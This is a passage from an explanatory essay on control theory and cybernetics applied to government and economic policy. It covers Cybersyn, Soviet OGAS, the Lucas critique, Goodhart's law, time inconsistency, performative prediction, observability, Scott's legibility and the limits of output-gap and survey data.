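Flores had lost faith too. Medina writes that after the first strike he saw that Cybersyn could not deal with runaway inflation, the lack of foreign credit, falling copper prices or hoarding. In control theory terms, the project improved the government's measurements of production but gave it no new instrument for acting on these problems. Chile's worst problems came partly from opponents, including the United States government, who were trying to make the economy fail.

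Cybersyn is weak evidence for or against cybernetic government. It lasted 22 months, and the finished operations room existed for the last eight of them. A fair test would have compared linked factories with similar unlinked ones, or counted how often an alarm reached a manager who did not already know about the problem, but the coup came before anyone could run one. The record therefore doesn't show whether the complete system would have worked, and it is no basis for blaming Cybersyn for shortages it had hardly begun to influence. The strikes do support the narrower claim that a cheap network quickly connecting people who have authority to act is useful in an emergency, though that would probably have been true without Beer's model.

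Later projects tried the ideas on smaller tasks. *Cybernetics and public administration*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, describes how Espinosa used Beer's methods to monitor a Colombian presidential programme against poverty. A shift from a top-down approach to one that started from local priorities was a key part of its success.

### The network that Soviet ministries blocked

A coup ended Chile's network, but Soviet plans for a national network failed for lack of support from the leadership. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, a Soviet military engineer, proposed linking the computers of large factories and government agencies to manage the economy, but Nikita Khrushchev did not support him. Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev from 1962, took up the idea on a far larger scale. His plan, known by its Russian initials as OGAS, called for a main computer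 centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and as many as 20,000 local terminals. In 1970 the Soviet leadership refused to fund it in full.

One reason was the cost, which would have been billions of roubles over decades. Another was the struggle over who would run the network. The finance ministry and the Central Statistical Administration were rivals, and a network that collected everybody's figures would have strengthened whichever controlled it. Benjamin Peters, in a history of these projects, blames unregulated competition among self-interested institutions and bureaucrats, and contrasts it with the state support and cooperation behind the American network that led to the internet.

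Nobody built OGAS, so it offers no evidence on whether such a network could have steered the Soviet economy. It does show that the offices that must supply the data and money may lose power if the system works, a problem that Beer's diagrams make easy to overlook. Chile's team met a milder form of this problem. The newly nationalised factories had few established managers left to object, and the team set up the telex network there in a few months. In energy and steel, which the state had owned for years, senior managers already had their own analysts, and Beer had to negotiate with each company separately.

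## From 1975: people who react to being steered

The Soviet ministries that blocked Glushkov's network were reacting to a controller that did not yet exist. The linear model cannot represent such reactions, because it keeps A and B fixed whatever people expect the government to do next. In the 1970s several economists worked out the consequences, and some concluded that control theory was the wrong tool for economic policy.

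### The Lucas critique

The argument was about the Phillips curve, the tendency of production to be high and unemployment low in years of high inflation. Many economists took it to mean that a government could achieve lasting gains in employment by accepting more inflation. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, described an economy in which the curve exists but disappears when a government tries to use it.

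Each firm in this economy sees the price of its own product but not the general price level. A baker whose loaves fetch 1% more than expected doesn't know whether people want more bread, which is a reason to bake more, or whether all prices have gone up, which is not. The best guess depends on how much the two kinds of price change usually vary. The share of the surprise that the baker should put down to bread is

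θ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the typical size (standard deviation) of price changes that affect only one product, and σ is the typical size of surprises in the general price level. If τ is 2 points and σ is 1 point, θ is 0.8. Suppose also that firms produce 1% more for every 1% by which they think their own price has risen relative to the rest. Over the whole economy the changes in single products cancel out, which leaves

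output gap = 0.8 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose inflation has averaged 2% for years, and everybody expects 2%. An economist who studies the records finds, correctly, that each extra percentage point of inflation has gone with 0.8% more production. The government therefore raises inflation to 4%, hoping for 1.6% more production every year. It gets that in the first year, if the change comes as a surprise. After that people expect 4%, and production falls back to normal while inflation stays at 4%.

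| Policy, once people are used to it | Relation in the data | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation around 2%, σ = 1 | gap = 0.8 × (inflation − 2) | 0 |
| Inflation around 4%, σ = 1 | gap = 0.8 × (inflation − 4) | 0 |
| Inflation around 4%, σ = 4 | gap = 0.2 × (inflation − 4) | 0 |

In the last row the government has made inflation erratic. Most price surprises are now general ones, so firms have learned to take little notice of them, and even the slope has changed. If λ stands for the government's rule for setting u, the linear model becomes

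x(t+1) = A(λ) x(t) + B(λ) u(t)

An economist who estimates A and B under one rule learns their values only for that rule. The economy may pass Kalman's test with those values, but applying the inputs calculated from them changes the rule, and with it the values of A and B.

Economists already knew that expectations mattered, and used past inflation as a proxy for them. Lucas showed that this can mislead too. If half of any change in inflation carries over to the next year, the best-fitting equation for production has a coefficient of 0.8 on this year's inflation and −0.4 on last year's. These add up to 0.4, which looks like a permanent gain in production for each point of permanent inflation, but the true gain is zero.

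Policy can still have large effects. Lucas also looked at a tax credit for firms that invest. Hall and Jorgenson had estimated its effect by assuming that firms thought it was permanent. If the credit is instead off for five years on average and then on for one, firms hurry to buy equipment while it lasts. By Lucas's rough figures, the effect is then about 4.5 times larger than under that assumption.

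The critique also has little bearing on short-term forecasting, because forecasters keep re-estimating their equations as behaviour drifts. It applies to comparisons between policies, which Lucas thought were possible only between rules that the public knows and understands, so policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond have to take them "into their confidence".

### Goodhart's law

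Charles Goodhart met the problem in practice at the Bank of England. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls estimating an equation for how much money people in Britain would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The equation looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending in 1971. The banks then competed for deposits by paying more interest, until some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and redepositing it. Broad money grew much faster than the equation implied, and within a couple of years the equation had broken down.

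Similar equations failed in most developed countries, usually worst for whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen to follow. Goodhart made this into a joke at a conference in Sydney in 1975. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, phrases it as the claim that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

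Goodhart's law has no underlying model and does not predict which regularities will fail or how soon. It is broader than the Lucas critique in that it also covers the controller's behaviour. An authority with a target wants to show success, and may change its own conduct or overlook other people's manipulation to do so.

The measure that central banks targeted became less reliable than the others, which bad luck alone would not explain. They chose the measure with the most stable record, and a record that is partly luck tends to get worse, but that would only make the measure about as unreliable as the others. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper from 1986, cites a comparison by Andersen of several developed economies. In each of them, the measure that policy targeted behaved differently from the measures it left alone.

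### Time inconsistency

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out to show that optimal control works when people have *rational expectations*, meaning that their forecasts use the available information and are not systematically wrong. But in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), they conclude that with such expectations "there is no way control theory can be made applicable to economic planning".

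Their argument starts from a society's objective S, which depends on people's decisions d₁ to d_T and the government's policies p₁ to p_T. People's decisions in each period depend on their earlier decisions and on *all* the policies, including later ones that they expect. The optimal plan is the sequence of policies that maximizes S, given how people respond. A plan is *consistent* if each period's policy is the best one given the decisions people have already made, and given that the government will choose later policies in the same way. Time inconsistency means that the optimal plan is not consistent. When period 2 arrives, d₁ is in the past, so a government that does what is best from then on ignores the effect that expectations of p₂ had on d₁.

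Kydland and Prescott's example is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government announces that it will not build dams there. But people know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be worth the cost, so they build, and the government builds the dams.

Inflation works the same way. In an example using the first row of the table above, the government wants zero inflation and production 2.5% above normal. Its loss is the square of inflation plus the square of production's distance from that 2.5% target.

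| What happens | Inflation | Output gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People believe a promise of zero inflation, and the government keeps it | 0 | 0 | 6.25 |
| People believe the promise, and the government then does what is best at that moment | 1.2 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| People expect the government to do what is best at each moment | 2 | 0 | 10.25 |

If people expect 2% inflation, the best choice for the government in the last row is 2%, so it is neither short-sighted nor mistaken in choosing it. It would do better if it could bind itself to zero. This is the argument for fixed rules, or for a central bank that cares less about booms than the government does.

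### How much control survives

Willem Buiter accepted the result but not that it justified rules that ignore events. In *The Role of Economic Policy After the New Classical Macroeconomics* (1980), he proved that when the future is uncertain, some feedback rule always beats the best fixed plan. The rule has to respond to new disturbances instead of re-optimising from the current state. Suppose production in the example also suffers unpredictable shocks of about 1 point, and the government can act after seeing them. If it promises zero inflation on average but allows 0.49 points of inflation for each point of lost production, expectations stay at zero and the loss from shocks is almost 40% lower than if inflation were always zero.

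Di Bartolomeo, Hughes Hallett and Acocella (2008) gave a more general reply by returning to Tinbergen's counting of instruments. In *Policy Games, Policy Neutrality and Tinbergen Controllability Under Rational Expectations*, they proved that his condition for hitting targets in every period is the same with or without rational expectations. The government in the inflation example doesn't meet this condition because it has two targets and one instrument. If it also had an instrument that raised production by 2.5% without surprising anyone, perhaps a hiring subsidy, it could reach both targets and would have no reason to break its promise.

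Policy can also fail because somebody else has control. Acocella and colleagues show that a government has no influence on a target if another player wants a different value for it and has enough instruments to reach all its own targets. In a well-known model from 1983, wage-setters set the money wage and care only about the real wage, so monetary policy cannot affect production. If the wage-setters also dislike inflation, they have two targets and one instrument, so the central bank regains some influence.

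With too few instruments, expectations can even help. Hughes Hallett, Di Bartolomeo and Acocella (2011), in *A general theory of controllability and expectations anchoring for small-open economies*, study models in which today's state depends partly on the state that people expect next:

x(t) = A x(t−1) + F xᵉ(t+1) + B u(t)

Policymakers can control the targets in a chosen period if two conditions hold. First, AF must not have an eigenvalue of 1, which ensures that the equations have a solution. Second, the matrix that collects the effects of all policies, including those announced for later, on that period's targets must have rank equal to the number of targets.

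For instance, let inflation this year equal the inflation expected next year plus 0.3 times the output gap, and let the central bank set the gap directly. The bank wants a gap of 1 and zero inflation this year. It sets the gap at 1 and announces a gap of −1 for next year and zero after that. People then expect inflation of −0.3 next year, which cancels the 0.3 from this year's gap, so the bank hits both targets with one instrument and one announcement.

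The plan is weakest next year, when the bank will have to cause the recession it announced, although it may well prefer another boom. Hughes Hallett and colleagues reply that a policymaker who can reach the best values has no reason to depart from the plan. That is convincing where there are enough instruments in every period, but this bank can reach its targets in only one period. The researchers accept that commitment is necessary if the conditions fail or the policy is too costly, and that announcements will miss their targets if the public has better information than the government. In one of their models, a bank that wants to hit four targets at once has to announce its interest rates three years ahead, which they concede may not be credible.

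Both sides in this exchange assume that people know how the economy works. Goodhart accepts that people do not keep making the same mistake, but calls it ridiculous to suppose that everyone knows the true model, because nobody does. People learn largely by watching each other, so their expectations may shift suddenly and together. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, cites work by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showing that Lucas's method is also open to his own critique. The method compares rules as if each would last for ever, but people who have seen governments change their rules will expect further changes.

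The evidence on how far estimated relations shift when policy changes is mixed. In 2001 the Swedish economist Jesper Lindé simulated economies in which the critique holds by construction. The relations shifted substantially, but the standard statistical test usually failed to detect the shift in samples as short as the real ones. Two years later Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer found that some American models with forward-looking expectations were less stable across policy changes than older models without them. Glenn Rudebusch argued in 2005 that past changes in American monetary policy had been too small to move the estimates much. An old estimate may therefore be good enough for a modest adjustment of interest rates, but it is a poor guide to a policy that nobody has tried.

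### Observers inside the system

Some cyberneticists had reached a similar point without economics. In 1974 Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, distinguished the cybernetics of observed systems from the cybernetics of *observing* systems, or second-order cybernetics. Somebody who describes a society, unlike somebody who describes a boiler, is a member of the system they describe, and the description may change what other members do.

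Second-order cybernetics adds the observer, with their own purposes and blind spots, to the things a theory of steering has to explain. It doesn't include any measure of how much a description changes its object, which matters in practice. A population census and a rumour that a bank is collapsing are both descriptions made from inside society, but only the rumour is likely to make itself true within days. Von Foerster did offer one precise idea, that repeating an operation on its own result can lead to a stable value. For example, repeatedly taking the square root of any positive number gives results that approach 1.

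The financier George Soros applied a similar idea to markets in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987), under the name *reflexivity*. Investors try to understand a situation, and by acting on their understanding they change it. Soros wrote this as two functions, with the participants' view depending on the situation and the situation on their view. For example, banks lend against the value of land, and the lending raises that value. If each 1% rise leads to lending that adds another 0.5%, an initial 1% rise grows to a total of 2%. If the lending adds another 1.1%, each rise is larger than the last until something interrupts the boom.

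In Soros's theory, investors' errors can drive events for years, which rational expectations theory rules out. But he left the two functions unspecified, so his theory is compatible with almost any price movement. It can explain a boom afterwards but not predict when the boom will end.

### Luhmann and Scharpf

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann used ideas from second-order cybernetics to argue that politics cannot steer the rest of society at all. In his theory, modern society consists of systems that each respond only to their own distinction. The economy deals in payment and non-payment, the law in legal and illegal, and politics in holding office or not. A new environmental law therefore enters the economy as a cost, and firms may respond by moving abroad or raising prices. Luhmann accepted that politics affects the economy, so B in the notation of control theory is not zero. But he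 thought politics could not direct those effects, and so had no access to B, because it can deliberately reduce only the differences it observes in its own terms.

Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist who directed a Max Planck institute in Cologne, answered him at a congress in 1988, and the two published their arguments the following year. Scharpf objected that it is ministries, unions and firms that act, not systems, and that these organizations can follow more than one logic at a time. A union leader, for example, understands wages, law and votes, and can bargain about all of them at once.

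For evidence, he compared Austria, Sweden, West Germany and Britain after the 1973 oil shock. Social democrats led all four governments for much of the decade and wanted to limit both inflation and unemployment. In 1979 unemployment was about 2% in Austria and Sweden, 3% in West Germany and 5% in Britain. Scharpf traced the differences to institutions. Austria's unions were centralised enough to hold wages down while the government and central bank supported demand. West Germany's independent central bank put price stability first, and Britain's many separate unions could not restrain wages for long.

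A comparison of four countries cannot show how much each institution contributed, and Scharpf agreed that success also depended on the problem at hand. Austria's approach worked less well when international interest rates rose in the 1980s. But if steering were impossible in principle, it would be hard to explain why some governments came so much closer to their goals than others. Luhmann's point holds up better as a warning about how little a ministry may know of the effects it causes.

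### When repeated re-estimation settles

Kydland and Prescott noted in passing what happens if a government responds to the Lucas critique by simply re-estimating its model. The new estimates lead to a new policy, which changes behaviour, which calls for new estimates. In most of their examples this cycle settled down, but in some it never did, and the attempt to stabilise the economy made it less stable.

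Machine learning met the same loop when companies began to retrain models on data that the models had influenced. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when it settles. They write θ for a model's parameters (not the share in Lucas's model), D(θ) for the data that people generate when the model is in use, and ℓ for the loss from prediction errors. Retraining picks the parameters that would have been best for the latest data:

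θ(t+1) = the θ′ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ′), with Z drawn from D(θ(t))

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same model. The theorem uses three numbers. The loss must curve upwards everywhere by at least γ as the parameters change (strong convexity). Its slope must change by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data (joint smoothness). And a change of one unit in the parameters must shift the data by at most ε, measured by how far one would have to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other. Retraining then converges to a single stable point from any start if

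ε < γ/β

People's reaction to the model must be weak compared with how clearly the data single out the best model. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

Suppose a bank predicts the share of applicants who will default, and charges more interest when the prediction is higher. Without any surcharge 6% default, and each predicted point adds 0.4 points through the higher interest. With squared errors, γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges if ε is below 1, and here it is 0.4. Starting from a prediction of 6%, the bank sees 8.4% default, retrains, and then sees 9.4%. With further retraining it ends up at 10%, where the prediction is correct partly because the higher interest causes some of the defaults.

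Suppose a traffic app forecasts how many of 100 drivers will take the main road, and drivers avoid the road if the forecast is high, so that the actual number is 100 minus the forecast. Here ε is 1. If the app forecasts 80, only 20 drivers take the road. Retrained on that number, the app forecasts 20, and 80 drivers take it. The app alternates between these forecasts forever, although a forecast of 50 would have come true. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later survey with the same main title, connects the newer theorem to one from the 1950s by Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, who showed that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it. The newer theorem also gives a way to find such a forecast.

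Later work has relaxed the conditions. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) show that training on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest converges for a wider class of problems. If the app averages its last two counts, its forecasts go 80, 20, 50, 65, 42.5 and then settle towards 50. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) defines people's reaction in terms of a model's predictions instead of its parameters, so the theory can cover neural networks.

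A stable model isn't necessarily the best one, just as a consistent policy isn't necessarily the best policy. If the bank measures the average squared error per applicant, the stable prediction of 10% has an error of 0.09, while predicting 0% has an error of only 0.06, because fewer people default without the surcharge. The bank becomes more accurate by changing how its customers behave. That benefits the customers here, but a system scored the same way could also do better by pushing people towards whatever behaviour is easiest to predict.

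Perdomo and colleagues also assume that a given model produces the same data whenever somebody deploys it. This assumption covers people who react to a prediction but not people who learn the rule behind it, as Lucas's firms do. A borrower who knows that the bank retrains every year might behave differently in anticipation, and the reaction would then change from round to round. The paper's experiment used real starting data but simulated the reaction with a formula, so ε among actual borrowers still has to be measured.

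## From 1998: what a state can observe

A government often cannot directly measure what it wants to steer. Control theory treats this problem separately from controllability. A system is *observable* if its outputs over time, together with the known inputs, are enough to work out its full state. Kalman introduced observability in 1960 as the counterpart of controllability. According to IEEE, the engineers' professional association, a control rule that needs the full state is impractical if the system is not observable.

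### Kalman's second test

Suppose the state at the start is x(0) and the inputs are zero. (If they aren't, the controller can subtract their effects, because it knows what it did.) The first reading is C x(0), the next is C A x(0), the one after that is C A² x(0), and so on. Stacking these tables gives

O = [C; CA; CA²; …; CAⁿ⁻¹]

Each row is one equation for the n unknown numbers in x(0). The equations have a single solution exactly when O has rank n, and further readings add no information, again because of the Cayley–Hamilton theorem. If the rank is lower, some states are *unobservable*, which the MIT lecture notes (2010) define as producing readings of zero forever. Adding such a state to the true one doesn't change any reading.

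In the two-variable economy, the gap keeps 0.8 of its value each period, and inflation rises by 0.3 times the gap. If the government observes only the gap, C is (1, 0) and CA is (0.8, 0). One row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 1. A gap of 1 will fall to 0.8 and then to 0.64 whether inflation is 2% or 20%, so the government cannot work out inflation from gap figures, however many it collects.

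If the government watches only inflation, C is (0, 1) and CA is (0.3, 1), so the observability matrix has rank 2. When inflation goes from 2 to 2.3, the gap in the first period must have been 1, and the gap now is 0.8 plus whatever input the government supplied. Policy reaches inflation only through the gap, so the gap is the useful variable to act on and inflation is the useful one to observe.

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved that the relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part of a system that is both controllable and observable, so records of inputs and outputs may give no sign that a hidden variable is missing. An economist with perfect records of policy and the gap would find that one equation fits them exactly, even if inflation were rising every period.

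As with controllability, passing the test doesn't make the task easy. If the two inflation figures are each wrong by 0.1 in opposite directions, the calculated gap is wrong by 0.67.

### The forest and the map

Kalman's test takes A and C as given. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the American political scientist James Scott described states that changed both. He called the result *legibility*, meaning how far a society has been arranged so that a state can read it.

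His model case is forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared a shortage of wood and wanted to know how much timber the crown's forests could yield. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had assistants walk side by side through a sample plot and mark every tree with a nail, using a different colour for each of five sizes. They started with a known number of nails of each colour, so subtracting those left over gave the number of trees of each size. Mathematicians calculated the volume of wood in a standard tree of each size, and foresters could then use tables to estimate the timber in a whole forest.

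Up to this point the officials had only chosen a C, which left out the fodder, fruit, bedding and medicinal bark that peasants used but the treasury could not sell. Then the foresters cleared the underbrush and replanted large tracts with a single species, often Norway spruce, all of the same age and in straight rows, until the real trees resembled the ones in the tables. In control terms, they changed A so that a few numbers would be enough to describe the forest.

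The first crop of spruce, which might take 80 years to mature, was a great success, but the second grew worse. The first had drawn on soil that the mixed forest had built up, and clearing away the dead wood and litter had removed much of what renewed the soil. Scott quotes an estimate that pure spruce lost 20 to 30% of its production within two or three generations. Soil fertility was observable in principle, since it affects how trees grow, but an official who judged it by the harvests would have needed at least two, about 80 years apart.

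Foresters disagreed more than this story suggests. By the 1880s, some in Germany were warning about disease and poor soil in single-species forests. In the 1920s the Swedish forestry scientist Henrik Hesselman, who also wanted high yields, argued for mixed forests for the same reasons.

Scott's other main case is the *cadastral map*, which shows every plot of land and links it, through a register, to an owner who owes the tax. The map works only if each plot has an identifiable owner. In the Russian villages of Novoselok and Khotynitsa, a household might farm 10 to 15 narrow strips scattered over different soils, which spread its risks. The villagers reallocated the strips from time to time as families grew or shrank. This was easy for them, because they only had to move small stakes along one side of a field, but a tax official in a distant office could not understand the arrangement.

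The Stolypin reforms, which began in 1906, changed how land was owned rather than how it was mapped. Novoselok became 17 independent farmsteads, and Khotynitsa became 10 farmsteads and 78 consolidated farms whose owners stayed in the village. An official could now find each farm on paper and tax it. But reallocation had been a feedback loop that matched land to family size, and the new system had no equivalent.

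People also resisted. Elsewhere in Russia, some peasants registered a consolidation but kept farming their strips as before. During the First World War, officials still did not know how much grain each farmer could spare, so they ruined some farmers while others hoarded grain. France taxed doors and windows as a proxy for the size of a house. In an early case of Goodhart's law, peasants responded by building houses with fewer openings, which harmed their health.

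Scott thinks catastrophes such as Soviet collectivisation and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian villagers require four things together: measurement, planners with an uncritical faith in scientific design, a state willing to use force and a society too weak to resist.

### Hayek and the knowledge that statistics leave out

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) had already argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that a central planner could never have the necessary data. Much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine or a ship about to sail half empty. Statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter to a decision. In control terms, the central office cannot build an output matrix C that captures them.

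His answer was to leave decisions to the people on the spot, who can learn from prices what they need to know about everyone else. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, without having to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

Both writers think the centre lacks local knowledge, but Scott explicitly rejects the conclusion that markets should take over. A price also reduces many qualities to one number, and he thinks large firms simplify as drastically as states do. The German forest supports his view, because the price of timber left out the same things as the foresters' tables, and a private owner seeking profit would also have had good reason to plant spruce.

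Hayek's planner fails by not knowing enough, while the officials in *Seeing Like a State* do damage by forcing society to match the little they know. Hayek's argument is strongest against a plan that depends on details, such as which factory gets which screws. A central bank that aims at 2% inflation needs only a few aggregates, which statistics can in principle supply.

### The cost of being invisible

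People sometimes need the state to see them. In *Perhaps. And Sometimes* (Cato Unbound, 2010), the economist Brad DeLong describes how the emperor Justinian tried in 542 to stop landowners from hiring soldiers away from the army for private business. Justinian could not see what happened on the great estates, but that did not make their tenants free. One of them, Anoup, was not legally a slave but called himself one when he begged his landlord for mercy over a debt. DeLong concludes that a state must be able to see its society to protect people from bandits and local magnates, but that a state with this ability can't protect them from its own mistakes and terror.

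Scott accepted much of this. He wrote that the same simplifications made public-health measures and relief for the poor possible. *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) gives the example of a road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut, which people in Durham call the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call the Durham Road. Several other towns have a Durham Road too. These names suit the locals, but someone bleeding after a car accident is better off telling the ambulance "Route 77".

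A ban on child labour is an input that inspectors cannot apply properly without knowing how old the children are, and birth registration gives the state that information. Revenga Becedas, Sant Fruchtman and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing the Evidence Gap in the Economic and Social Benefits*, found 18 studies of the effects of registering births, deaths and marriages. One covers American states with a minimum working age in the early twentieth century. Among children born before their state had a birth registration law, those below the minimum age were 3.6 percentage points more likely to attend school than those old enough to work. Among children born under such a law, the difference was 6.5 points.

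Many of the other studies compare registered people with unregistered ones, so part of the apparent benefit may come from differences between families that register and those that don't. The state can benefit from registration too. In one Tanzanian district, registered people were about 23 percentage points more likely to pay council tax. But according to *Population perspectives and demographic methods to strengthen CRVS systems*, the births of about a quarter of children under five worldwide are unregistered, as are 40 to 60% of deaths. People without proof of identity often can't get health care or schooling.

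Visibility is still not enough if nobody acts on the information. In *Measuring State Self-Legibility in the Digital Age*, Phillips compared different government records of the same schools and clinics. He concludes that "not much" happens when one of them becomes legible.

### Boom or slump?

Even a state with excellent statistics may be unable to observe what it is trying to control. The output gap is the difference between what an economy produces and what it could sustainably produce. Nobody can measure sustainable output, so economists estimate it from the trend. Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, tested eight ways of doing this on American data. For each quarter from the mid-1960s to 1997, they calculated the gap using only the figures available at the time, then recalculated it using the data of 2000.

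The revisions were about as large as the gaps. With five of the eight methods, the first estimate had the wrong sign more than 40% of the time, which is little better than chance for deciding whether the economy needs stimulus or restraint. The Federal Reserve's staff did no better in the 1980s and early 1990s, when their typical revision was 2.84 points and the typical gap was 2.44.

Corrections to the published data explain only a smaller part of the error in early estimates of how far an economy is from its sustainable level. The error arises mainly because, when production falls, it may take years to tell a temporary dip from a slower trend. During the recession of 1975, the simplest method (a straight line through past growth) showed a deep slump. With the data available in 2000, the same method put the 1975 economy roughly at its sustainable level. Better figures from factories and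 shops would therefore not remove most of the error.

By Kalman's test, inflation should help, because in the two-variable economy the gap can be calculated from it. Orphanides and van Norden tried two methods that use inflation this way and found them no more reliable than the others. The test assumes that the coefficient linking inflation to the gap, 0.3, is known. If the true coefficient is 0.15, a 0.3 rise in inflation means a gap of 2 instead of 1. In practice, economists have to estimate this coefficient from the same short and changing record, which adds more errors.

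The errors also lasted, which makes them more harmful than random noise. If the government in the two-variable economy always reads the gap 2 points too low, and each period sets its input to remove the gap it sees, the true gap settles at 1.6 while the government sees −0.4. Inflation then rises by 0.48 points a period, or 4.8 points after ten periods, while the government believes the economy is slightly too weak. Errors that changed sign every period would mostly cancel out.

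Orphanides and van Norden conclude that a strong response to the output gap could stabilise an economy if the measure were reliable, but can cause instability when it isn't. Policymakers can get around a lasting error by responding to *changes* in the gap, since a constant error doesn't affect them. Official estimates for the 1960s and 1970s were even further off, so some of the policy that let American inflation rise may have been a sensible response to estimates that greatly overstated the slump.

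*The Federal Reserve's output gap*, a later study, finds that the Fed's estimates are no longer biased in one direction, as they were in the 1980s, but that revisions to them are still as large as the gap itself. Estimates can change substantially even after many years, so the "final" figure that researchers use as the truth may also be revised.

### Fewer answers

The raw data have also become harder to collect. The United States takes its unemployment rate from a monthly survey of households. In November 2025 only 64% of them responded, the lowest rate in recent history, according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys*. Its explanations include the difficulty of reaching people, the time a survey takes and worries about privacy. There was no unemployment rate for October. *More than Missing Data* (Miller and Pitts, 2026) describes how the government shutdown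 cancelled that month's release, and how the delays kept the Atlanta Fed from publishing its wage tracker, which uses the same data.

A survey with a low response rate can still be accurate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the unemployment rate, cautions that response rates are a poor guide to bias. Suppose 4% of respondents are unemployed. If 4% of nonrespondents are too, the survey is right at any response rate. If 6% of nonrespondents are unemployed, the true rate is 4.7% when 64% of people respond and 4.2% when 90% do. The survey cannot show which case applies, because it does not record whether nonrespondents are unemployed.

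A fall in survey response can also lead to further falls. *USDA data shortcomings create ‘circular problem’ for farmers* (Yarrow, 2026) reports that a federal survey of what American farmers planned to plant in 2026 had a response rate of 37.6%, the lowest ever. If fewer replies make the forecasts less accurate, farmers have less reason to trust them or to reply next time.

For now the damage seems limited. The experts consulted for *Federal Statistics* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, said that the monthly jobs report generally meets users' needs, though occasional large revisions make it less useful for quick decisions. The government plans to let households respond online from 2027, but officials told GAO that tight funding may delay this. Some experts also suggest using administrative data, such as unemployment insurance records. These require no interviews, but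 they leave out people the programme doesn't cover, including most of the self-employed. Replacing a survey with these records changes C and may omit a group that the survey reached.

### Machines that read the files

States rely on forms and codes partly because reading everything else used to take too much work. Language models make it easy to read letters, inspection notes and case files, so an office could in principle let people describe their circumstances in their own words. Whether this makes a society more observable depends on what the office does with the text.

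For about a decade, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has used machine learning to turn employers' descriptions of workplace injuries into standard codes that clerks used to assign by hand. The readings may be cheaper and more consistent, but C has hardly changed, because a new row would need a new question. A housing office would add a row if it searched a million old letters for mentions of damp, which its forms did not cover. If it keeps the letters, it can search them again later to answer another question, whereas the German foresters could not go back and examine a forest they had already felled.

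A machine reader also simplifies in its own way. Five hundred clerks make different mistakes, many of which cancel out in the totals, but one model used in 500 offices makes the same mistake in all of them. If it misread only the letters in one regional dialect, and these made up 3% of the post, it would be 97% accurate overall, yet that region's problems would be almost invisible, as inflation is to a government that watches only the gap. Comparing a sample of the model's readings with careful human ones would reveal this only if somebody checked each group separately. Applicants would also adapt, and if they had a language model write whatever the office's model rewards, their letters would contain less and less information about them.

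Being able to read irregular records easily weakens one of a state's motives for remaking society to fit its forms. Scott describes a deputy in Napoleonic France, Lalouette, who proposed collecting every local farming custom, classifying them all and making them law. Customs varied from farm to farm and from year to year, so any written version would have been partly arbitrary and would have frozen them. Local notables could have had their preferred version written down, and others would have lost rights they depended on. A language model might do the collecting and sorting in weeks, but somebody would still have to decide whose account of a custom counts. Once the record determines who may graze animals where, it changes how the society behaves (A) as well as what the state observes (C).

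## From 2000: how much information control needs

Kalman's test shows whether a controller's readings determine the state, but it assumes the readings are exact, so it does not show how many bits they must carry. From 2000 onwards, physicists and engineers worked out the minimum number of bits, which is very small for a single quantity. Governments had many times that minimum during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the information reached them too late.

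### What one bit can do

In 2000 Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much a controller gains by looking before it acts. Let X be the state of a system before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards and C the chosen action. Then

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

The left side is the uncertainty the controller removes. ΔH_open is the most that any fixed action can remove without first observing the state (*open-loop* control). The last term, the *mutual information* H(X) − H(X|C), is the number of bits that the choice of action carries about the state. With each bit of this information, the controller can therefore remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than open-loop control could.

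*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) gives a simple proof of the bound. After the controller has taken its reading, the average remaining uncertainty is H(X|C). The controller can then do no better than a blind one facing this smaller uncertainty, so it removes at most ΔH_open more. Somebody who doesn't know which action the controller chose is at least as uncertain about the result as somebody who does, and the bound follows.

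Suppose a set of railway points is equally likely to lie left or right, and the only control is a button that flips them. Pressing it without looking leaves the initial one bit of uncertainty unchanged, so ΔH_open is zero. A perfect sensor supplies one bit of information, which lets an operator always bring the points to the left. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, it supplies 0.53 bits, and the points end up on the wrong side one time in ten, leaving 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

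Ashby's law covers the case where no fixed response can reduce uncertainty, so ΔH_open is zero. With buffering, ΔH_open is the log₂ k that Ashby subtracted. The newer result also covers actions with uncertain effects, where ΔH_open can be negative.

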